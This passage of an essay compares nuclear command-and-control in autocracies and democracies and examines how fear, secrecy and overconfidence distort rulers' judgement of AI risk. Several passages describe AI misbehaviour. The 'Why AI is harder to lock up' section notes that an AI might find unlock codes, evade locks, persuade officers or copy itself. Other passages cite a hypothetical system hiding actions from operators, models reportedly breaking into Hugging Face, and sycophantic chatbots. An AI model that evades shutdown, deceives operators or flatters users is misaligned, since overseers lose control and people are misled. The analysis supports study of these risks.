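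Much of this would be hard for outsiders to observe, but procurement contracts could show some of it. Chinese police contracts were public enough for economists to count purchases of facial recognition. Similar contracts could show whether buyers demand working shutdown controls, pay for independent tests, or reject systems that fail them. A government that required only proof of loyalty would be coup-proofing its AI the way rulers have coup-proofed their armies.

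## How autocracies and democracies have controlled nuclear weapons

A single crew with a working warhead can destroy a city, so a ruler who fears his generals has to control the nuclear weapons themselves. Giving the generals fewer of them, as he could with tanks, isn't enough. Autocracies and democracies have both had to control nuclear weapons for decades, and their choices are useful evidence on which kind of government is more careful with a technology that could ruin it.

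### Always and never

Leaders want their nuclear weapons to always work when they order a launch and never go off without that order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma because measures that serve one goal usually undermine the other. Arceneaux (2021) explains the trade-off in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*. If a country keeps its weapons assembled, crews can fire them before an enemy destroys them, but an officer could also fire them without permission. Storing the parts separately prevents this, but an enemy may strike before anyone has put the weapons together.

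Negative control prevents accidental or unauthorized use of a weapon through measures such as code locks, separate storage, and rules against handling a weapon alone. Positive control ensures that a weapon fires when the leader wants it to.

In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished two kinds of control over nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the weapons, or the means of unlocking them, to themselves. Under delegative control, military commanders can fire them on their own. Feaver expected governments to delegate more if they trusted their armed forces or had little time to respond, because an enemy could destroy a small or exposed arsenal within minutes.

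Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects that every government has to delegate eventually, since soldiers do the firing, so the useful question is when. A little arithmetic shows why the answer changes in a crisis. Let a be the chance that an attack cuts the weapons off from the leader, and F his loss if they then fail to fire. Let m be the chance that somebody who is able to fire does so without permission, and U the leader's loss from that. He gains by handing over the weapons if

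a·F > m·U

Suppose *F* and *U* are equal. In a quiet month, *a* might be 0.01% and *m* 0.1%, so a ruler should keep the weapons locked. In a crisis, *a* might rise to 10% and *m* to 2%, so he should hand them over. But a ruler who expects his own officers to turn on him might put *m* at 20%, and he should keep the weapons locked even in a crisis.

### American locks and advance orders

American civilians and soldiers argued for years over who should hold nuclear weapons. The Defense Department won full custody of the weapons at military storage sites 14 years after the first transfer of nuclear components, according to an official history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015).

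President Dwight Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack might kill him or cut him off, so in 1957 he authorised a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions that followed. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on American forces abroad, even one with conventional weapons. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording, thought that giving such authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions.

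In 1960 American inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft on the runway with live nuclear bombs, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and one young American sentry to stop him from taking off. President John Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, June 1962), which ordered locks for these weapons. The locks, now called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

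The memorandum's attachment, by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, lists four things that the locks might achieve:

- stop a deranged individual;
- meet the legal and political requirement that Americans control the weapons;
- prevent American or allied troops from using them without authority in a crisis or battle;
- make them useless to anyone who seized them by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would work well against the first danger and deter the third, but couldn't yet guarantee protection against the fourth. Locks for every weapon assigned to NATO would cost about $23 million, less than 0.05% of a year's American defence spending. They wouldn't make the weapons less reliable, and headquarters could give the codes to officers in the field in an emergency.

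Even so, the Air Force was slow to accept real locks on its Minuteman missiles in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, long said that until 1977 the code that unlocked them was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to unlock or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by quoting the 1973 manual's instruction to leave the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. He also pointed out that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. An official history from 1977 also describes removing the unlock code from the launch centres. Blair seems to be right, although the zeros didn't let one person start a war, because two officers had to act together.

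The Air Force made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant letting one of the two officers sleep during a shift, so it needed a proper lock to compensate. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* confirms that crews now get their codes from outside.

### Soviet guards and Perimeter

The Soviet Union used its security service, the KGB, as a check on the army's control of nuclear weapons. A source quoted in the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1963) reported that the KGB guarded the warhead depots and escorted warheads to the troops, that the army kept its missiles elsewhere, and that only the Communist Party's Central Committee could release a warhead. The CIA had not checked this account, but it fits later ones.

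By the early 1990s a special directorate of the Soviet defence ministry held the stored warheads, but most long-range missiles already had their warheads mounted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Controlling the Nuclear Arsenal* describes the safeguards as rather strict. A missile crew needed a 12-digit code from higher command and had three tries to enter it. Headquarters near Moscow would learn of any unauthorised attempt and could disable the missiles. Unlike the Americans at the time, the Soviets were believed to have code locks on submarine missiles too.

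Some weapons were less tightly controlled. SIPRI cites a Russian source who said that some old short-range weapons had poor locks or none. In October 1962, Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes that their crews could fire without a code. According to an officer aboard one submarine, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare its nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping practice depth charges, but his colleagues talked him out of using it.

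The Soviet leader's powers were limited as well. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, he could order a launch only after the early-warning system had signalled an attack. To strike first, he and the defence minister had to order the central command post to produce the signal by hand. The military could therefore prevent him from starting a war alone, whereas an American president can order a strike without anyone's consent.

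This centralisation left the Soviet arsenal vulnerable to an attack that killed the leadership. One answer was Perimeter, a system of rockets that would fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders and unlocking codes. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes it as almost wholly automatic. Once the general staff had switched it on, sensors would check for nuclear explosions and a break in communications, and the system would then form the launch order. Only a small team was needed, to carry out some mechanical steps.

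*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a different account. The designers planned a mode in which the rockets would launch automatically unless somebody stopped them in time, but the Soviet Union apparently never deployed it because people might be unable to stop the process once it started. Instead, a person in a command centre had to give the order. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the small team could refuse, and both rest largely on what insiders said.

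If the second account is right, Perimeter is the best example in nuclear history of an autocracy giving up some capability because it feared losing control of a machine. Two of those insiders also told Wired, in interviews quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew his forces would retaliate even if he died had less reason to fire at the first alarm. Blair notes that the United States dealt with the same problem by trusting commanders with the authority to retaliate.

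### China's central storage

China went furthest in keeping the parts of its nuclear weapons separate. Narang describes warheads stored apart from missiles, with a central depot that supplied smaller regional sites. The chair of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, apparently had to approve each step towards readiness. Missile units reportedly practised fitting warheads after a simulated nuclear attack, so China seems to have been willing to absorb an attack before preparing to fire.

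Narang suggests that China kept its nuclear weapons under tight central control because no neighbour threatened to overrun it with conventional forces and because the Party wanted to keep control of its army. The Party had some reason to worry, because during the Cultural Revolution the military commander in Xinjiang reportedly threatened to take over the nuclear test base there.

The practice of storing warheads apart from missiles is changing. A submarine on patrol has to carry missiles with their warheads attached. In 2024 SIPRI's yearbook suggested for the first time that China might be keeping a few warheads, perhaps 24, on missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, although a loaded missile need not have a warhead on it. South Asian Voices (2026) warns that China and India, followed by Pakistan,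 are making the region more dangerous by keeping their nuclear forces at greater readiness.

Xi Jinping has allowed this despite showing little trust in the officers involved. In 2023 he replaced the two leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, with men from the navy and air force. He most likely allows it because he fears an American strike on his missiles more than he fears a disloyal missile crew.

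### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan has had four military takeovers since 1947, and whoever was in power tried to control the bomb. Arceneaux recounts that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto put a close friend in charge of the atomic programme in 1972 and tried to keep the army out, but General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977 and took over the programme. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) reports that the Strategic Plans Division, a military body, has legal and actual authority over nuclear matters on the prime minister's behalf. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 further strengthened the army by reserving command of the nuclear forces for an army officer.

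In peacetime, Pakistan keeps its warheads partly disassembled and away from the missiles. It also screens its nuclear staff every two years, a practice it adopted after the scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad. But the parts are probably no more than ten kilometres apart, and technicians on the bases can probably bypass the code locks. The army expects to assemble the weapons early in a crisis because it thinks it would lose a conventional war with India. Narang points out that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because any brigadier who had a battery of short-range nuclear missiles and lost contact with headquarters would have to decide for himself whether to fire.

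North Korea's dictator, Kim Jong Un, wants sole control of his nuclear weapons, but also wants them launched if an attack kills him. A law passed in September 2022 gives him all decisions about the weapons. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires the forces to strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. It doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would start the strike. Narang had argued in 2019 that such a plan would be rational for Kim because his communications might fail as soon as a war began.

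Because Kim fears for his life, he has promised by law to give up control at the moment when a mistake is most likely. This fits poorly with the expectation that dictators will insist on control because they fear for their lives. The law makes killing him more dangerous for his enemies, but a false alarm or a broken cable could now have terrible consequences. The threat could also be a bluff, since it may protect him even if he has never built the system.

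### Britain and India

Britain and India are both stable democracies with obedient armed forces, but they have made nearly opposite choices about how to control their nuclear weapons. British submarines carry everything their crews need to launch nuclear missiles, so the crews don't need a code from London. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the captain what to do if he can't reach the government, and the captain keeps it in a safe. The defence ministry said in 2007 that code locks weren't relevant to submarines because so many people had to act together to launch a missile. The United States had added an outside control to its submarines in the 1990s. British governments had left such matters to the armed forces since the 1940s, and naval officers have argued that the country should trust them.

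India's civilian leaders kept the army almost entirely out of the control of nuclear weapons. At least until the mid-2000s, one civilian agency held the nuclear cores and another held the triggers and detonators, while the armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. The prime minister has to approve each of four steps, from arming the weapons to releasing them. Arun Prakash, a retired Indian admiral, told Arceneaux that politicians feared the bomb would give the military too much power at home, though India's army has never attempted a coup.

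| State | Type of government | Main methods | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | Code locks, advance authority for a few commanders | Prevent unauthorised use, retaliate if the president is dead |
| Britain | Democracy | Crews able to fire without outside codes, prime minister's letter | Retaliate if London is destroyed |
| India | Democracy | Parts held by separate civilian agencies, prime minister's approval at each step | Keep the army out of nuclear decisions |
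| Soviet Union | Party regime | KGB guards, code locks, Perimeter | Prevent unauthorised use, retaliate if the leaders are dead |
| China | Party regime, increasingly personalist | Central storage, now some missiles at higher readiness | Keep the Party in control, more recently survive a first strike |
| Pakistan | Elected government dominated by the army | Parts kept separate until a crisis, then early handover | Protect the weapons at home, deter India |
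| North Korea | Personalist | Decisions by Kim alone, automatic strike if his command is attacked | Deter an attack on Kim |

### Whether autocracies kept tighter control

The Soviet Union and China controlled their nuclear weapons more tightly than the United States and Britain did for most of the Cold War, which fits the idea that autocrats have a special reason to keep control of dangerous technology. But India, a democracy, was about as strict as China, and neither Pakistan nor North Korea expects to keep tight control for long once a crisis begins.

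Arceneaux tested Feaver's idea that leaders delegate control of nuclear weapons when they trust their armed forces, and found that it fails for India and Pakistan, which ought to be easy cases. The idea predicts that India would give the weapons to its loyal army, but India didn't. It also wrongly predicts that Pakistan, with its unstable politics, would keep its weapons locked up even in a crisis. The idea fits Pakistan better if the army is counted as the leadership, since it is in charge there and so isn't handing weapons to an institution it distrusts.

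Arceneaux instead asks whether the country has a much stronger conventional enemy next door, whether coups, rebellions or mass protests threaten the regime and, if neither is true, how much independence the army normally has. A strong enemy pushes a government towards delegation and domestic danger pushes it towards central control, so a country with both, such as Pakistan, keeps control in peacetime and delegates it early in a crisis. Using these questions gives the right answer in nine of ten cases, more than using regime type does, although Arceneaux knew most of the answers when choosing the questions.

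Autocracy isn't one of Arceneaux's factors, and it matters only because autocrats are more likely to fear a coup or revolt. That fear makes them cautious only if it is stronger than their fear of a foreign army, which it clearly isn't for Kim.

### Accident or mutiny

Most of these measures were aimed at disobedient people. All four of Wiesner's objectives for the American locks concern someone using or taking a weapon without permission, rather than a weapon going off by accident, as in an aircraft crash. The KGB's guards and India's divided custody also did more to keep soldiers from using the bomb than to make it safer in an accident.

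Governments also tried to guard against accidents. SIPRI reports that many Soviet weapons had features to prevent a nuclear explosion in a fire or fall, and that many missiles would blow themselves up if they went off course. But although the Soviet state watched its warheads closely, its concern for safety was very uneven. In October 1960, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin hurried repairs on a fuelled missile at the Baikonur launch site to meet a deadline, and the engineers weren't allowed to drain it first. It exploded and killed dozens of people, including Nedelin.

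Democracies have feared mutiny too. When French generals rebelled in Algeria in April 1961, France set off a nuclear device at its Saharan test site. Some historians think the government hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels.

In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They cut his communications at his holiday home in Crimea, including the link to his nuclear briefcase. The head of the KGB was the main organiser, and the defence minister, who had his own nuclear briefcase, joined the plot. The military and the KGB were supposed to watch each other, but decades of Soviet precautions against rogue officers gave Gorbachev no protection when the heads of both organisations turned against him.

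If autocrats applied the same priorities to AI, they would be good at stopping officers from misusing a system but might be careless about the system's faults. Perimeter is the main evidence against this, because the worry there was that the machine would work exactly as designed and nobody could stop it.

### Near misses that nobody reported

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many more dangerous incidents involving American nuclear weapons than the official record suggested. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

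Three days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while somebody was running a test tape that simulated an attack.

Sagan pieced these stories together from declassified files and interviews about thirty years later, and found that military commands had often played down such incidents or failed to report them. The people who knew most about a near miss were usually the ones their superiors would blame for it. Sagan's explanation applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, since American and Soviet generals both want to be promoted.

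Blair gives more recent examples. Missile crews slept on duty for years, violating the two-person rule, and the Air Force ignored it. It took a freedom-of-information request to make public a list of nearly 1,500 incidents, some trivial and some serious, involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013.

Democracies have freedom-of-information requests, congressional committees, and former officers who can contradict the Air Force in public. These are an advantage, but they work slowly. The public learned of Eisenhower's advance orders only in the early 1980s, and the National Security Archive, a private research group, had to appeal before it got the text in 2001. The Soviet government, which had said that Nedelin died in a plane crash, admitted the truth after 29 years. If AI companies and agencies took even a tenth as long to disclose their near misses, the models involved would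 already be obsolete.

### Why AI is harder to lock up

A nuclear weapon provides most of its value while in storage, by deterring attacks. India could leave its bombs in pieces for years and still have that deterrent, so negative control had little downside until a war came. An AI system, by contrast, is useful only when it is running. A ruler who locked up his surveillance system except in emergencies would lose most of its value, so the safety tax is likely to be much higher for AI than it was for Kennedy's locks.

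A warhead also has no goals of its own, and code locks work partly because the warhead never helps people get past them. An AI system with its own goals might look for the code, find a way around the lock, or persuade the officers on duty that this was the emergency they had trained for. Requiring two people to agree protects against one bad or deranged person, but much less against an AI adviser that both of them trust.

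Counting also works less well for AI models than for nuclear warheads. SIPRI reports that Russia collected about 6,000 short-range warheads from other parts of the former Soviet Union in less than six months, with at most two in each rail car. Once the last warhead left a depot, none remained there. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so counting the originals wouldn't reveal the theft. The model could also, in principle, copy itself.

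Finally, governments owned the bombs, so Kennedy could order locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO with a short memorandum and argue with the Air Force about the rest. But companies build most advanced AI in both China and the United States, and they sell it to millions of customers who expect it to be available.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for AI systems that resemble weapons. A government could keep an AI built for cyberattacks on machines with no network connection, require two agencies to act together to start it, and run it only on the leader's order. It could also keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any use of those weapons. But if autocrats treat these AI systems as they have treated warheads, many will relax the rules when they feel threatened from abroad, and an AI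 system may be harder than a warhead to secure again afterwards.

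## How bad information and overconfidence distort the judgement of risk

In the worked example, an autocrat who estimates the risk from AI correctly is much safer than the elected leader, but he loses that advantage if he estimates the risk at less than an eighth of its true size. His estimate depends on what other people tell him and whether he believes them.

### Why warnings stop on the way up

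The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him anything he might dislike, so a dictator who frightens everybody can't know who really supports him. Wintrobe was writing about political support, but the same fear keeps other bad news from a ruler, including news that an AI system is unsafe.

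Suppose an engineer at a state laboratory finds that a new surveillance system sometimes hides its actions from its operators. He tells the head of the laboratory, who would have to explain why nobody noticed earlier. The head tells the ministry's project manager that the system needs more adjustment. The manager, who chose the laboratory, mentions a small technical matter to the deputy minister. The minister, who has already promised the ruler a finished system by the national holiday, tells the ruler that it is on schedule. Nobody in this chain has to lie outright. If each of the five people reports two thirds of the risk he knows about, the ruler learns of roughly 13% of it, close to the one eighth at which his advantage disappears.

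A feared ruler also punishes accidents severely, which might seem to give officials a reason to speak up. Let m be the punishment for bringing bad news, D the punishment for an accident, p the chance that an accident happens and the official takes the blame, and g the value he puts on doing the right thing. He speaks up if

p·D + g > m

Suppose a subordinate who finds a fault faces a punishment of 1 if he reports it and a 5% chance of a punishment of 10 if he hides it. Hiding it would also trouble his conscience, which he counts as equal to a punishment of 0.6. The expected penalty for hiding the fault is then 1.1, so he reports it. If the ruler doubles both punishments, the penalty rises to 1.6 for hiding the fault and 2 for reporting it, so he keeps quiet. Harsher punishment leaves the ratio between the two threats unchanged but makes his conscience matter less by comparison. The ruler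 could punish only concealment, but he usually discovers it after the accident.

### Growth figures and satellite pictures

Nobody has measured how much AI risk officials hide, but economists have measured how much governments exaggerate growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official GDP with satellite measurements of each country's lights at night, which grow brighter as an economy grows and are hard for officials to fake. Suppose that a 10% increase in light goes with 3% reported growth in free countries but 4% in dictatorships. The extra point would suggest exaggeration, unless dictatorships differ from free countries in some other way that affects their lights.

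Martinez finds such a gap and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A dictatorship that reports 5% a year would then actually be growing at 3.7%. After 20 years, its economy would have grown by 107%, not the official 165%.

In a 2018 draft, Martinez reports that differences in economic structure, electrification, urbanisation and statistical capacity don't explain the gap. It also widens when a government has more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. Democratic governments would like to exaggerate too, but Martinez told VOA (2022) that the press, opposition legislators and freedom-of-information requests keep a check on their numbers. By contrast, the Soviet state executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research.

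These figures show what governments publish, which may not be what their rulers believe. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he didn't trust GDP figures and watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. An error of 35% is also much smaller than the eightfold error that would cancel the autocrat's advantage. But growth is fairly easy to check, for example with satellite pictures, and a ruler who doubts his laboratories' safety reports can't check them that way.

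### Chernobyl

The Soviet government badly wanted to avoid a nuclear disaster, but its secrecy helped to cause the one at Chernobyl. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown, and the authorities hid the details even from people who ran similar reactors. Tests in Lithuania in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut down a reactor of this type, could briefly raise its power instead. The operators at Chernobyl didn't know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button on 26 April 1986, seconds before the reactor exploded.

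That morning the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported moderate radiation, relying on instruments that couldn't show a higher reading. His head of civil defence had found much higher levels, but Bryukhanov left them out of his report. Nearly 50,000 people in the neighbouring town of Pripyat went about their Saturday as usual, and the evacuation began about 36 hours after the explosion.

Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By then the leadership knew the accident was very serious, so bad information no longer explained its silence. The parade in Kyiv went ahead on 1 May. Many children in the region drank contaminated milk, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer. Prompt warnings would have prevented many of these cases.

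If an AI accident happened in a dictatorship, subordinates might hide the early signs from the ruler, and the ruler might then hide the accident from everyone else, including foreign governments that could help contain it.

### AI that learns from frightened people

AI might seem to free a ruler from relying on frightened subordinates for information, because he could collect data on everyone and have software analyse it. Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the main handicap of dictatorships, the concentration of information in one place, into an advantage.

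Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI will often make an autocrat's information worse. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and repeats them. If police train a system to find dissidents using old arrest records, it will point them towards groups they already distrust. They will arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that the system was right. The people it singles out can protest or sue in a democracy, but they mostly can't in a dictatorship, where the officials who could correct the system share the prejudices built into it. As a result, the statistics that reach the ruler repeat his own opinions.

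Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admits that the essay offered plausible claims rather than proof. The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of the argument in "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang proposes that people under repression stop writing what they think, so an AI system trained on their posts has no examples of the language it is supposed to detect.

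Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. He then examined how well AI could learn to censor from data that censorship had already shaped. There were three main results:

- The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI was.
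- Its accuracy fell further in political crises, when people began to say what they really thought.
- Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly.

Yang's AI therefore performed worst in the situations where a ruler would most need it. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the exiled Hong Kong politician Nathan Law doubts that foreign data can fully fix this problem, because people inside China use coded words that rarely appear on Western sites. He adds that human censors still decide the ambiguous cases.

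The experiment concerns censorship and would apply equally well to a system that measured public discontent, but it applies less directly to faults in AI. Repression doesn't distort a computer's activity logs, so a ruler with honest engineers could still find out what his systems had been doing. People write the incident reports, though, and they have the same reasons to be careful as people who post on Weibo.

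Officials may also exaggerate these reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials suppress alerts when their leaders demand stability and inflate them when the leaders demand vigilance. A ruler who announced that he was worried about rogue AI might receive hundreds of exaggerated warnings and miss the real one. Companies that sell surveillance systems add to the problem by overstating how reliable the systems are.

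A ruler could ask a chatbot instead of a minister, but chatbots often flatter their users. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus describes a Princeton study which concludes that flattering AI can leave people certain of things that aren't true. Presidents and chief executives use chatbots too, though they have more people around them who can safely disagree. Censored data can also affect them. Yang and Margaret Roberts note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that propaganda and censorship in autocracies can influence the answers of AI developed in democracies.

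### Purged advisers and past success

Even a ruler who receives accurate warnings may not believe them. In the first half of 1941, Joseph Stalin received dozens of reports that Germany was about to attack. He had removed the head of military intelligence, Ivan Proskurov, the year before, and his successor, Filipp Golikov, told Stalin that many of the warnings were probably disinformation. Stalin's regime had shot two earlier heads of military intelligence in 1938, so Golikov knew he might be killed for disagreeing. Five days before the invasion, the head of state security sent Stalin a report from a source in the German air force. Stalin replied with an obscenity and called the source a disinformer.

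*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how a rational dictator gets into this position. Repression makes him safer for the moment, but he would suffer more if he fell. He therefore cares more about his advisers' loyalty and less about their competence, and makes worse decisions as a result. Three days before the invasion in 2022, Vladimir Putin scolded his foreign intelligence chief on television for hesitating over a question. Xi Jinping may have a similar problem. His military commission had seven members when his term began, but after investigators targeted two more of his senior generals in January 2026, only Xi and one other active member remained.

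Having so much to lose makes a dictator want to avoid a disaster, but it also leads him to get rid of the people who could warn him of one. This is a serious problem for the argument that autocrats will be careful because the stakes are high for them.

Past success makes the problem worse. Putin seized Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting, which may well have encouraged him to expect a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022. Long-serving rulers also tend to have been lucky. If 100 dictators each faced the average autocrat's yearly risk of losing power, about 22 would still be in office after ten years, even if none had any skill. Each survivor would remember many warnings that came to nothing, and would probably credit his own judgement.

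### The belief that the state can pull the plug

In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026; also published in The New York Times), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. Kuo is describing an attitude, not an official plan, but the idea isn't absurd. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the government cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months, which no American president could easily do.

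An off-switch does not always prevent a disaster, as Chernobyl showed. Shutting down an AI system works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Shutdown also fails if the system has already copied itself to computers abroad. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to autonomous AI as other states, and compares them to a dictatorship that can't stop the wind from blowing pollution across its border. A ruler may also be unwilling to switch off a system that runs the country's payments or monitors his enemies.

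A ruler who overestimates how well an off-switch works can badly underestimate the danger from AI. Suppose he thinks that it would stop 95% of rogue systems, when it would stop only half. He then believes that 5% of the original risk remains when 50% does, so his estimate is a tenth of the true risk, like that of the second autocrat in the worked example.

Some Chinese doubts about the danger come from uncertainty about how advanced Chinese AI is, rather than from confidence in the state. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. That doubt may be fair, since Chinese models are some months behind, but it will soon be out of date if they catch up.

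Not everyone in Beijing thinks that AI will be easy to switch off. Thorbecke also notes a warning in China's AI safety framework that AI may begin to accelerate its own development. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. It is much harder to know whether Xi shares their concern.

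### Bad news in democracies

Elected leaders usually hear bad news, but they and their voters may reject it because of who brings it. Jacob Wallace and colleagues found in 2023 that, once all adults in Florida and Ohio could get a Covid vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republican voters than among Democratic voters. Many Republicans saw the vaccine as the other party's cause, even though a Republican administration had paid for its development. AI safety hasn't divided Americans this way yet. In Gallup's 2025 survey, large majorities in both parties wanted safety rules even if those rules slowed AI development. If one party made AI risk its own issue, voters in the other might start to dismiss it.

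Elected leaders sometimes punish officials who report bad news, too. In August 2025, Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures, which he said, without evidence, were rigged. Democracies also manipulate their statistics. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used night lights to study this manipulation and found that overstating growth by about 1% came before a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

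Still, an elected leader finds it harder to stay ignorant. Newspapers reported the dismissal of the statistics chief the same day, and investors could compare the official job figures with private ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had missed the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs. The letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar published, couldn't force OpenAI to answer, but it made the problem visible to the public and the president.

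### The dismissals at OpenAI

A warning passes through fewer people to reach the head of an AI company than to reach the head of a state. The chief executive may know the researchers personally and can try the model himself. But he also depends on investors who want good news, and employees who warn him may lose their jobs.

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

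The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the break-in, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

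Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the researchers did. A company needs to protect its secrets, partly because thieves could misuse a stolen model. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. The three researchers fear that the company's statements have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, an engineer who has found a fault may now think reporting it is riskier.

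Insiders have made such complaints before. In Fortune (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes an open letter from June of that year, in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

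Companies can also fail to act on a warning even when they don't punish the person who gives it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut off cooling water. An engineer at the plant's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send new instructions to its other customers. It hadn't done so by March 1979, when much the same sequence of events destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission exposed the company's failure to pass on the warning that October.

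The researchers at OpenAI risked far less than critics in China do. They could publish their letter, talk to reporters and look for work at a rival. In December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a dangerous new virus. Police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false rumours, a few weeks before he died of the disease.

### Rival channels of information

Dictators know that their subordinates hide things from them, so they look for other sources of information. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read, and petition systems that let citizens complain directly to the authorities. A ruler worried about AI could likewise have several teams test the same system and report to him separately. If a warning has an 80% chance of getting past each of five people, it has only a 33% chance of reaching the top. With three separate chains of five people,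 the chance that at least one warning gets through is 70%.

An autocrat's reporting channels are rarely independent of one another, because everyone in them fears him. In 1941 soldiers, spies and diplomats all warned Stalin of a German invasion, and he believed none of them. In 1979, seven years before the Chernobyl accident, the KGB reported serious construction faults at the plant to the Party leadership. The report bypassed the nuclear industry's managers, as a rival channel should, but the construction programme continued.

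A reporting system doesn't help a ruler much if local officials decide what goes into it. China built an online system after the 2003 SARS epidemic so that Beijing would hear of new diseases quickly. Farrell and colleagues recount that officials in Wuhan avoided using it in the first weeks of Covid, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

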